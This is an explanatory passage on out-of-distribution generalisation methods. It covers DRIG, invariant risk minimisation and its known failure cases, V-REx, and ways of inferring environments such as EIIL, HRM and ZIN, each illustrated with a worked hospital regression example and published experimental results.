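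DRIG's guarantee assumes a linear causal model whose coefficients are the same in every environment. It also assumes a reference environment where the noise, which here includes the effect of any intervention, is weakest in every direction. Under these assumptions, DRIG minimises the worst-case loss over new environments whose noise exceeds the reference level by at most γ times the average excess in the training environments.

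In one of the paper's examples, the second environment adds a random amount to X, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Its mean square is 1.25, with 0.25 coming from the mean and 1 from the variance. DRIG scales up protection against the full 1.25, but anchor regression scales up only the 0.25. The difference grows with the number of inputs. With two training environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts beyond the training range in at most two directions. DRIG can do so in every direction if the training interventions affected every variable.

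DRIG changes the model for the two hospitals only slightly. If we weight them by number of patients, the second coefficient falls from 0.76 at γ = 1 to 0.6 at γ = 1.67, and stays there for any larger γ. At 0.6 the excess loss is 0.16 at both hospitals, so there is no gap to penalise. This is the lowest possible worst-case excess loss for A and B, but the excess loss at C is still 2.56, compared with 3.10 for the pooled model. DRIG's guarantee doesn't apply here because the coefficients of Y differ between the hospitals and neither hospital can serve as the reference.

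Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on human cells in which experimenters had altered the activity of single genes. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a change to one of the ten genes. For testing, they used environments with changes to genes outside the ten, and kept the 50 where least squares, trained on unaltered cells, did worst. DRIG's largest error across these 50 fell as γ rose, levelling off at about γ = 5. Anchor regression also improved on least squares but had a larger worst-case error than DRIG. Testing only where least squares did worst exaggerates the gain over least squares, but doesn't obviously favour DRIG over anchor regression.

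They also predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients two to three days after admission, using 31 inputs. They trained on 784 patients from four US regions and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, while anchor regression did not. These data had no reference environment either, so DRIG can help when its main assumption fails, although 67 patients from one hospital are weak evidence.

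### Penalising unstable inputs

Gu and colleagues penalise each input according to how much its usefulness varies. For each input they fit a separate one-input regression in every environment and measure how far the resulting predictions differ from those of the pooled one-input regression. That spread is the input's weight w. The method then minimises

½ × (pooled loss) + γ × (w₁|β₁| + w₂|β₂| + …)

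where the β's are the model's coefficients. An input with the same coefficient everywhere has a weight of zero and incurs no penalty.

We can work this out for hospitals A and B, now weighted equally, so that the pooled model is (1, 0.6). X₁ has a coefficient of 1 at both, so w₁ = 0. X₂ has coefficients of 1 and 0.2, each 0.4 away from the pooled value, so w₂ = 0.4. For a model (1, c) with c at least zero, the objective is, apart from a constant,

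½(c − 0.6)² + 0.4γc

and the minimum is at c = 0.6 − 0.4γ, until c reaches zero at γ = 1.5.

| γ | Second coefficient | Excess loss at A | At B | Average of A and B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1 |

The first reductions in the coefficient on X₂ give the most protection for the least added loss. Reducing it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 0.04 to the average loss at A and B and takes 0.60 off the loss at C. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0 adds 0.20 and takes off only 0.44. The average loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so small moves away from the pooled model increase it only slightly. This is the best argument for partial protection, but environment invariant least squares can't provide partial protection here because it goes straight from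 the pooled model to dropping X₂.

The penalty also has a worst-case interpretation. For the hospitals, it guards against every environment in which the covariance of X₂ with Y is within 0.4γ of 0.6. Gu and colleagues note that this set is wide only for inputs that varied in training, whereas ambiguity sets defined by a distance from the training data treat all directions alike. They measure success by the improvement over predicting zero for everyone, which makes the method more cautious than minimising the worst-case excess loss. At γ = 1 the covariance ranges from 0.2 to 1, which just covers A and B, and the method picks 0.2. Minimising the worst-case excess loss over the same range would give 0.6.

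If X₁ and X₂ were correlated at both hospitals, the coefficient of X₁ alone would differ between A and B, so the method would penalise X₁ as well. Gu and colleagues therefore also try groups of up to k inputs and give each input the lowest penalty weight it gets in any of them. Searching for an invariant set is NP-hard in general, but searching only these groups is feasible when k is small. With a large enough γ, the method leads to the causal model, provided that each true cause belongs to some invariant group of at most k inputs and the environments differ enough to expose the spurious inputs.

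In one experiment, Gu and colleagues predicted the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, from those of other large US companies. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. They scored each model by its R², the share of variation it explains, in its worst test period. A negative score means the model did worse than a forecast of no change. For American Tower, their method scored 0.13, the best rival 0.05 and DRIG −0.55. For Simon Property Group, their method scored 0.05 and every rival scored below zero.

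We can learn little about anchor regression from these results, because Gu and colleagues set all means to zero in each period, which removes its penalty. They also report anchor regression and lasso, a standard form of penalised regression, as a single result. In a second experiment, they predicted four climate measures for 2020 after training on 1950 and 2000, and anchor regression came closest to their method on all four. Their method's average error was about 3% lower, which is less than the typical variation between runs on different random samples of the training data.

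DRIG did best in the experiments of Shen and colleagues but worst of five methods on both stocks in the other paper, so neither paper's results justify preferring one method in every setting.

### Choosing the strength of protection

In all three methods the user chooses γ, and the right value depends on how far the next environment will differ from the training ones. When there are many training environments, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend a form of cross-validation that holds out whole environments. They fit the model on the rest for a range of values of γ and choose the value that minimises, for example, the 90th percentile of the held-out environments' errors. For normally distributed data, the theoretical value of γ is 2.7 for the 90th percentile and 3.8 for the 95th. But they advise against relying on these figures for real data, and the best value for the bike rentals was somewhat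 lower.

Cross-validation assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments in much the same way as the training environments differ from each other. It also needs plenty of environments. With only two hospitals, holding one out leaves one for training, so there are no differences between hospitals to learn from.

In the newest of the three methods, Gu and colleagues (2025) choose γ using a separate validation environment. For the stocks, they used the 200 days between the training and test periods. The choice can be good only if the validation environment is representative. In our hospital example, we would choose γ = 0.5 if the validation hospital had a second coefficient of 0.4, γ = 0 if it were like hospital A, and γ = 1.5 or more if it were like hospital C.

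Data from the target are better, even without outcomes. Shen and colleagues extend DRIG to choose γ and the environment weights so that the weighted training data match the variances and covariances of the inputs at the target. The method can also use a few outcomes from the target if they are available. In the cell experiment, the method did better than those that used only the training data, and a more flexible version also beat least squares fitted to the target's own labelled cells when there were few of them. But it would not help with our hospitals unless we had outcomes from C. The inputs have the same distribution at all three hospitals, so we could not tell from C's inputs alone that the effect of X₂ is reversed there.

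Background knowledge about likely shifts can sometimes replace data. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends anchor regression to shifts that the user specifies, which need not be centred on the training average. A clinic that expects older patients could protect its model against that change without also protecting it against a shift towards younger patients.

The same paper warns that the protection can be weaker than the chosen γ suggests. Often the true anchor, such as a patient's income, can only be measured with noise, and the method then protects against a smaller set of shifts. In the example with X and H, if noise makes up half the variance of the recorded anchor, setting γ to 5 protects only as much as a γ of 3 would with the true anchor. The user can't tell from a single measurement how much of it is noise, and so doesn't know the real level of protection. With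 two separate measurements of the anchor, a modified version of the method restores the full guarantee.

A user who knows nothing about the target can still decide how much accuracy to give up at the known sites. The error threshold that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2026, which discards any model that does too badly at an observed site, starts from a similar decision. If we accept an average excess loss of at most 0.20 at A and B, we can reduce the second coefficient to 0.4 but no lower. Whether that reduction gives enough protection depends on the next hospital.

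## What does invariant risk minimisation require, and when does it fail?

The methods described so far assign a weight to each recorded input, such as age or albumin. They aren't much use for photographs or X-rays, where no single pixel is stable or spurious. Any stable feature, such as an animal's shape, has to be computed from many pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a way to train a neural network to compute stable features from data labelled by environment.

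### One final predictor for every environment

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find a representation for which the same final predictor is the best possible one in every training environment. Formally, IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

L(w∘Φ, e₁) + L(w∘Φ, e₂) + …

subject to the condition that, in each environment e, no other final predictor w′ makes L(w′∘Φ, e) smaller than L(w∘Φ, e).

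In the cows-and-camels example, the background predicts the animal more reliably in one training environment than in the other, so no single w is best in both if Φ keeps the background. One w can be best in both if Φ discards the background and keeps the animal's shape. Without the condition that one w must be best in both, the problem is pooled training with equal weight on each environment.

For squared error and similar losses, the condition means that the expected outcome, given the features, is the same in every environment. This is weaker than the strict test in invariant causal prediction, which also compares the residuals across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in the outcome vary between environments because this variation doesn't change which prediction is best.

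### The practical version

The problem has two levels, because checking a single candidate for Φ means finding the best final predictor in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a version that an ordinary training algorithm can handle, IRMv1. It minimises the sum, over the training environments, of

L(Φ, e) + λ · (slope of L(w·Φ, e) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its predictions. The first term is the ordinary loss. The slope in the second term is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The user chooses λ, which sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. Setting λ = 0 gives pooled training.

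The slope changes smoothly as Φ shrinks a spurious feature to zero, whereas a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best final predictor in each environment, can jump. If Φ multiplies the feature by a tiny number, the best final predictor can multiply it by a huge number to compensate. The distance therefore stays large as the tiny number shrinks, then suddenly vanishes when it reaches zero. Fixing w at 1 also prevents a model from reducing its penalty by shrinking Φ and enlarging w without changing any prediction.

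Arjovsky and colleagues prove that reducing w to a single number loses nothing if the representation and the final predictor are both linear.

### IRM at the two hospitals

The best coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are (1, 1) at hospital A and (1, 0.2) at hospital B. For a model (s, t) at a hospital whose best coefficients are (1, b), the slope is zero when the average of prediction times error is zero, which works out as

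s² + t² = s + bt

So we need s² + t² = s + t at A and s² + t² = s + 0.2t at B. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.8t = 0, so t, the coefficient on X₂, must be 0. Then s² = s, so s is 0 or 1. The only models with no penalty are (1, 0) and the useless (0, 0). IRM picks (1, 0) because its loss is lower at both hospitals.

This model passed the lenient test of invariance earlier but failed the strict one. It also meets the condition at hospital C, where b = −1, but only because we set the first coefficient to 1 there too. With a finite λ, IRMv1 keeps a little weight on X₂, because moving slightly away from (1, 0) in that direction reduces the loss and barely changes the penalty.

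IRM can also find invariant models that a search over subsets of inputs would miss. If X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 at every hospital, no subset except the empty one would have the same coefficients at A and B. But X₁ − 0.5X₂, the part of X₁ that is uncorrelated with X₂, has a best coefficient of 1 at both. IRM would therefore return (1, −0.5), which has an excess loss 0.75 lower than predicting the average for everybody at each of A, B and C. However, its excess loss at A is 2.25, much higher than the 0.16 of the model (1, 0.6).

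### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues supported IRM with an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited the accuracy of predicting the label from the digit to 75%. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

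| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Pooled training relied mainly on colour, while IRM mostly learned to ignore it, even though colour's reliability varied only between 80% and 90% in training. However, the comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the reversed test environment. A user would not have data from that environment. When later researchers chose settings without it in the DomainBed benchmark, IRM and pooled training both scored about 52% on coloured digits.

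### Equal losses instead of a shared predictor

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a different test of invariance, which is that the model should have the same loss in every environment. Its main method, V-REx, minimises

(sum of the losses) + β × (variance of the losses across environments)

Setting β = 0 gives pooled training with equally weighted environments. A large β forces the losses in different environments to be nearly equal, even if that means a higher loss in the easiest one.

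The paper proves that equal losses can identify causes in a linear causal model. If every cause of Y is among the inputs, and the environments include interventions that set each input to three different fixed values, then only the causal coefficients give equal losses in every environment. The proof needs three values because a wrong model's loss is a quadratic function of the value an input is set to, and a quadratic can give the same loss at only two such values.

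V-REx and IRM choose different models for the hospitals. If the noise is equal at A and B, the losses are equal when (1 − t)² = (0.2 − t)², so t = 0.6 and V-REx returns (1, 0.6), as DRIG does when γ is large. This model fails IRM's condition because multiplying all its predictions by 1.18 would reduce the loss at A, and multiplying them by 0.82 would reduce it at B. IRM instead chooses (1, 0), which V-REx rejects because its loss is much higher at A than at B. The theorem about causes doesn't determine which model is better, since it assumes that Y's own mechanism is fixed, and here it differs between the hospitals.

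V-REx's answer also depends on the noise. Let the variance of the noise at A exceed that at B by some amount, and let β be very large:

| Extra noise variance at A | V-REx coefficient on X₂ | Excess loss at A | Excess loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

When outcomes at A are harder to predict, V-REx makes the model worse at B to match. IRM returns (1, 0) in all three rows, because noise unrelated to the inputs doesn't affect its condition. The V-REx paper acknowledges this weakness, and its simulations confirm that the method does badly when noise differs between environments.

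V-REx has an advantage under covariate shift, where every environment has the same best predictor and IRM's condition therefore adds nothing to pooled training. V-REx still pushes the model to improve where it fits badly. On the original coloured digits it scored 68.7%, close to IRM, using the settings chosen for IRM. The paper then made the two training environments also differ in their mix of labels, digits or shades, and V-REx did better than IRM in all three versions. This was partly because IRM failed completely. When the imbalance was severe, none of 340 random settings got IRM above chance, while between 2% and 24% of them did so for V-REx.

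### Too few environments

IRM needs enough environments to expose every spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many are needed in a model with a binary label. In this model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. For another d features, the average for each label changes between environments. The input is a linear mixture of all these features, and data are unlimited.

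IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features if there are more than d training environments, where d is the number of changing features, barring coincidences. With d or fewer environments whose averages are linearly independent, it always uses some of the changing features. This is because some combination of the changing features has the same best coefficient in every training environment. Finding this combination means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown per changing feature, so there are enough unknowns for a solution. The combination meets IRM's condition and improves accuracy, so IRM selects it instead of leaving the changing features out.

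The same thing can happen in the hospital example, where IRM could rule out the one unstable input because there were two hospitals. Suppose we add a third input, X₃, uncorrelated with the others, with a best coefficient of 0.2 at A and 1 at B. The sum X₂ + X₃ then has a best coefficient of 0.6 at both hospitals, so (1, 0.6, 0.6) meets IRM's condition. Its excess loss is 0.32 at each hospital, against 1.04 for (1, 0, 0). IRM therefore returns (1, 0.6, 0.6), the same coefficients as pooled training with the hospitals weighted equally. If both unstable coefficients are −1 at a new hospital, the excess loss there is 5.12, compared with 2 for (1, 0, 0). A third training hospital would solve the problem unless its coefficients on X₂ and X₃ also added up to 1.2.

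Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, some models that meet the invariance condition use only the spurious features. These models have lower error than the best stable predictor in every environment where the spurious features are informative enough.

Photographs may have hundreds of changing features, and few data sets have hundreds of environments. But not all data require that many. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten causes, ten spurious inputs and three environments, IRM came closer to the causal coefficients than pooled training or invariant causal prediction did. Those environments differed only in their noise levels, which is probably easier to handle than ten features that each vary in their own way. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two environments are often enough in practice, but their theorem for linear models requires more environments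 as the number of inputs grows.

### Representations that aren't linear

IRM was meant for neural networks, but Arjovsky and colleagues say that they could not prove a guarantee for them. Rosenfeld and colleagues explain why one would be hard to get. They construct a model that ignores the changing features for inputs close to the centre of any training environment, as the ideal model would, but uses them for all other inputs, just as the pooled model does.

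If there are many changing features, nearly all the training data fall in the first region. The model therefore looks invariant, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of changing features grows. But if a new environment's centre is far enough from the others, almost all its data fall in the second region, where the model does no better than one trained on the pooled data. If the changing features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and the pooled model worked reasonably well in each training environment, the model is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs.

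This proves that the IRM objective barely penalises such a model, not that training a network with IRM would produce one. The model also fits the few training cases in the second region better than the ideal model does, so its total score can be better, and telling the two models apart could take exponentially many samples. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar methods. In their setting, the only remedy is to have training environments that cover the range of possible new ones, and pooled or distributionally robust training should then work about as well as IRM.

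### When the penalty checks too little

The single number w in IRMv1 causes a separate problem, which Kamath and colleagues show in a simplified version of the coloured digits. The label is 1 or −1. One input represents the digit and matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other represents colour and matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the expected squared error with unlimited data.

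| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any final predictor | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM works as intended. The version with a single multiplier, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, does worse than pooled training because it relies even more on colour. When the digit and the colour both point to 1, it predicts 0.96, although the best prediction is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, it predicts 0.29, although the best predictions are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too strong and the second too weak, and these errors cancel exactly in both environments. Multiplying all predictions by a common number therefore can't improve the model,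 so the penalty is zero. Full IRM rules out this model because a more flexible final predictor could correct the two errors separately.

Kamath and colleagues show that adding more environments does not help if colour matches the label at least 72% of the time in each one, because the single-multiplier version still picks the same model. The failure was less severe in experiments with real networks and coloured images, where IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss.

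A large λ is also risky when samples are finite. Suppose we train on A, B and C. With the exact coefficients, (1, 0) satisfies all three conditions. But if we estimate the coefficients from patient records, the one on X₁ might be 1.02 at A, 0.98 at B and 1.01 at C, and then generally only (0, 0) satisfies all three conditions exactly. In Kamath and colleagues' example, changing the match rates by half a percentage point or less made the single-multiplier version predict 0 for every input. We need many environments to rule out spurious features, but adding more makes it less likely that any useful model is exactly invariant in the data. A moderate λ avoids this problem, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

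Even full IRM can choose badly when several models are invariant. In another of their examples, one invariant model has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while a second has a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on the environment. If the second model's loss is near 0.455 in all the training environments, IRM picks it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

### When the stable features explain everything

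In the coloured digits, the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time, so colour adds information. In many other image tasks, the object's shape fully determines the label. A person who labels a photograph "cow", for example, has usually looked only at the animal. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRM can fail in such cases even with infinitely many environments.

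Suppose the label always equals a stable input, which is 0 or 1. A spurious input, also 0 or 1 in training, usually matches the label. A classifier that gives the stable input a weight of 1 and the spurious input a weight of 0.5 makes no mistakes in any training environment. No final predictor could do better, so the classifier counts as invariant if loss is the share of wrong answers. But if the spurious input is 3 in a new environment, its term outweighs the stable input's, and the classifier gets every case with label 0 wrong.

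Pooled training and IRM both succeed in this setting, even if they give some weight to the spurious features, when every combination of stable and spurious features in the new environment could also have occurred in training. If the spurious features can take new values, both methods can fail. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee success if the stable features can take new values too and there was a clear gap between the two classes in training. Several boundaries separate the training classes equally well but classify inputs further out differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because the outcomes determine the slope, which applies at any distance.

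For the middle case, where only the spurious features take new values, Ahuja and colleagues add an information limit. Among the models that predict well enough, their method selects the one whose output carries the least information, in practice by penalising the variance of the output. In the example, keeping both inputs takes more information than keeping only the stable one and doesn't improve accuracy, so the limit removes the spurious input.

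On a simulated task of this type with three environments, test error was 42% for pooled training and 45% for IRM. Adding the information limit reduced both to zero. With six environments, pooled training with the limit had an error of 2%, but IRM with the limit had 43%, so combining the two penalties is not reliably better than using the limit alone. The limit cannot replace invariance either, because on its own it favours a spurious feature that is simpler than the stable ones and more predictive in training, as colour can be.

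### What recent papers change

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows when the problem that IRM addresses arises. Li's model has one stable signal and one spurious signal, each of which matches a yes-or-no label with some probability. Li proves that a standard regularised classifier trained on pooled data follows the spurious signal once that signal matches the label more often in training than the stable one does. This does harm in a new environment only if the spurious signal is less reliable there than the stable one.

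The coloured digits fit this description closely. In training, colour matched the label 85% of the time and the digit matched it 75% of the time, so a classifier trained on the pooled data should follow colour and be right about 10% of the time in the test environment. The network scored 17.1%. In the example where IRMv1 backfired, the digit already predicted the label better than colour did, so the pooled classifier was following the digit and IRM had little to fix. In Li's simulations, the same classifier was more accurate than the stable signal when the spurious signal was right 85% of the time in the new environment, and less accurate than chance when the spurious signal was right 35% of the time. Li doesn't propose a new method, and the result doesn't weaken any of the objections to IRM.

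A new impossibility result concerns a different training objective, maximal coding rate reduction, which trains a representation to spread the data out while keeping each class compact. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) add an IRM-like condition that requires one coding rule to be optimal in every training environment. They prove that a representation using only a spurious feature can satisfy this condition exactly and still lead to almost 100% error when the feature's correlation with the label reverses. This holds even when another feature predicts the label perfectly and every possible test input could have occurred in training.

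The result doesn't carry over directly to IRM, because whether IRM detects a spurious feature depends on the loss. With squared error, the best coefficient on the feature would change with its reliability, so IRM would detect the difference between environments. With a loss that counts only wrong answers, following the feature would be the best way to use it in every training environment, so IRM would miss the difference.

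*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds how far a model's average loss in new environments can exceed its training loss. One part of the bound shrinks with more data or stronger regularisation, which is relevant to the concern about unstable estimates. The other part is about 2.8 times the largest possible loss, multiplied by the average distance between the training and new distributions. On Zheng's scale, where distances run from 0 to 0.83, an average above 0.35 makes the bound larger than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. As Zheng acknowledges, more patients or a better choice of λ would not reduce this second part.

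Other work relaxes what IRM requires from the data. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to learning without outcome labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) replaces environment labels with the order in which the data were collected, and trains a representation until a statistical detector can no longer detect that conditions changed during collection. This helps when data have no natural division into environments, as when a robot works outdoors while the light changes continuously through the day. But the training data must still contain some of the change that matters.

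## What can be done when the environments are not labelled?

Invariant causal prediction, DRIG and IRM all compare environments, so they need each case to be labelled with its environment. Many datasets lack these labels, because their makers merged several sources without recording which cases came from which source, or removed the labels to protect people's privacy.

Suppose someone merges the records of hospitals A and B and deletes the hospital names. If we split the patients at random, the best coefficient on X₂ is about 0.76 in both halves, as in the pooled model. X₂ then looks as stable as X₁, and IRM returns the pooled model.

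Even when environments are labelled, the labels can be too coarse. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs, each signed by one of two photographers. In both labelled environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. One photographer signs most of the cats in the first environment and most of the dogs in the second. Comparing the environments shows that the signature is unstable, but the background looks stable. We would have to separate out the cats on grass and the dogs in water to see that the background is unstable too.

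### Splitting by what a biased model gets wrong

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, a method that first searches for the environments that a given model suits worst, whereas IRM searches for a model that suits the environments it is given.

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data.
2. Keep that model fixed and give each training case a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
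3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs labels.

On the coloured digits, the reference model relies on colour. Creager and colleagues prove that the penalty for such a model is largest when one environment contains the images where colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. Colour then always predicts the right label in the first environment and the wrong one in the second, while the digit predicts the right label 75% of the time in both. EIIL scored 68.4% on the test images, compared with 13.8% for pooled training and 65.5% for IRM with the original environment labels. EIIL could do better than IRM because colour's reliability differed by only ten percentage points between the original environments.

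Another test of EIIL used Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with only 56 waterbirds on land in the training data. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, reached 84.6% on the worst combination using the true group labels.

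EIIL only works if the reference model has learned the wrong feature. If fewer than 15% of the labels in the coloured digits are flipped, the digit predicts the label better than colour does, and a pooled model tends to follow the digit. With less than 10% flipped, EIIL failed and pooled training did well. With two classes, the penalty is also just as large if each environment contains only one class, and no feature, including the digit, is invariant across that split.

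A method called FEED is meant to make the reference model learn the shortcut. It divides the data into two random groups and trains a classifier on the first, using a loss that gives more weight to cases the classifier already classifies correctly and confidently. Networks usually learn simple shortcuts early, and this loss reinforces them. After each pass, FEED assigns each case to the first group if the classifier predicts it better than a reversed version of the classifier does, and to the second group otherwise. On Waterbirds, 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land ended up in the second group, and most of the other six had backgrounds that looked like water. FEED also separated the coloured digits perfectly with only 10% of the labels flipped, a setting in which EIIL could not find a useful split.

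*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) explains why an ordinary model's errors can be a poor guide to the environments. On Waterbirds, such a model still classifies 62% of its worst group correctly, so splitting the data by its errors would spread the spurious correlation over both environments. XRM therefore trains a pair of networks and gradually changes the training labels to reinforce the networks' bias. Ideally, the pair would end up misclassifying every minority example. Like FEED, XRM assumes that the easiest feature to learn is the spurious one.

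### Alternating between grouping and learning

Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) doesn't use a separate reference model. It improves the groups and the predictor in turn.

1. Treat all the inputs as possibly unstable.
2. Fit several different relations between the unstable inputs and Y, and assign each case to groups according to how well each relation explains it.
3. Train a predictor that selects inputs, with a penalty if the slope of its loss varies between groups.
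4. Treat the inputs that the predictor left out as the unstable ones, and return to step 2.

Each step helps the other, because better groups reveal more unstable inputs, and leaving the stable inputs out of the clustering makes the groups easier to tell apart.

In one simulation, 95% of the 2,000 training cases came from an environment with a strong spurious correlation and 5% from one where it was reversed. The largest error over ten test environments was 0.465 for HRM, 0.472 for IRM with the true environment labels, 0.608 for pooled training and 0.613 for EIIL. HRM's error was 0.577 after one round, so most of the gain came from repeating the steps.

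This simulation suits HRM because every input is either stable or unstable. HRM selects among recorded inputs, so it can't handle images directly, but *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to neural network features. With both HRM and EIIL, the user must choose the number of groups. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) addresses the case where this number is unknown, for data that track systems over time.

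### Why merged data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that merged inputs and outcomes alone aren't enough to identify which features are stable. Their example has two equally large environments and two ways the data could have arisen.

| | Digit matches label | Colour matches label | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% | digit |
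| Second process | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | colour |
| Merged data, either process | 75% | 85% | unknown |

The digit and colour mismatch the label independently of each other, so the merged data are the same in every other respect too. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases under either process. A method given only the merged data must therefore return the same model for both processes. Lin and colleagues show that for any merged data with spurious features, some other process produces the same data with different stable features.

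They then built a version of the coloured digits in which colour was the stable feature. In their tests, EIIL scored 67.2% on the usual version but 17.8% on this one. On the new version, pooled training scored 80.1%, and IRM with the true environment labels scored 84.7%.

The hospital example has the same problem. Suppose the coefficient on X₂ depends on an unrecorded gene, so that it is 1 for 70% of patients and 0.2 for the other 30%, and both hospitals have the same mix. Their merged records would look exactly like the merged records of A and B. But the best coefficients would be (1, 0.76) at both hospitals, and dropping X₂ would be a mistake. Someone using a clustering method might correctly separate the two types of patient and still draw the wrong conclusion about the hospitals.

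All these methods therefore rely on an assumption about which relations are spurious. EIIL assumes that ordinary training learns the spurious relations, and HRM assumes that they differ more between clusters than the stable relations do. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

### What extra information is enough?

Lin and colleagues propose using a further variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected each case. Their method, ZIN, groups cases by Z alone. It searches for the grouping that makes the invariance penalty largest while training a model to keep the penalty small. Under some technical assumptions, it identifies the stable features if Z meets two conditions:

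- Once we know the stable features, no grouping based on Z tells us anything more about Y.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes its relation to Y.

Both conditions are also necessary. The first rules out using Y to form the groups. It also rules out assigning each case freely, as EIIL does, because the assignments can then depend on the outcomes. The second requires Z to be related to the changes that matter. Admission dates could help separate A's patients from B's if the hospitals supplied records from different years, but not if both supplied records at a steady rate over the same period.

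Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on newer houses, with the year of construction as Z. The largest error for any test period was 0.48 for ZIN, 0.67 for pooled training and 0.68 for IRM with the training houses grouped by decade. They also trained models to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was spuriously related to gender. ZIN's accuracy on the worst group was 47.6% with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when it was given the gender.

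More information doesn't help if it breaks the first condition. ZIN was trained to recognise land cover on other continents and tested on Africa. It scored 66.1% with location as Z but 62.5% with climate, which breaks this condition because it helps to predict land cover directly. Pooled training scored 58.3%.

Work from 2026 still depends on assumptions of this kind. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves a robustness guarantee for a finite penalty. To identify the causal relation, however, it also assumes that no invariant prediction is correlated with the noise in the outcome, an assumption that hidden confounding can violate. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) shows that differences between environments can sometimes identify the invariant inputs when identical environments can't.

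### Is a split worth making?

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, measure how much a dataset would gain from a split. They start with the usable information in the inputs, meaning how much the inputs reduce the loss of the best model of a chosen type:

I(X → Y) = (lowest loss without X) − (lowest loss with X)

For a split E, they calculate the same quantity with a separate model in each group and take the average, I(X → Y | E). Predictive heterogeneity is the largest gain that any allowed split offers:

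H = maximum over E of I(X → Y | E) − I(X → Y)

We can calculate the gain for several splits of the merged hospital records, using linear models and squared error. Suppose X₁ and the noise are each normally distributed with variance 1.

| How we split the patients | Gain in usable information |
|---|---|
| By hospital | 0.134 |
| At random | 0 |
| By whether X₁ is positive | −0.64 |
| By whether X₁ and the noise have the same sign | 0.41 |

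The gain from splitting by hospital equals the average excess loss of the pooled model, since separate models would remove all of it. Splitting by the sign of X₁ has a negative score because knowing the group already provides part of the information in X₁, and the best model is the same in both groups.

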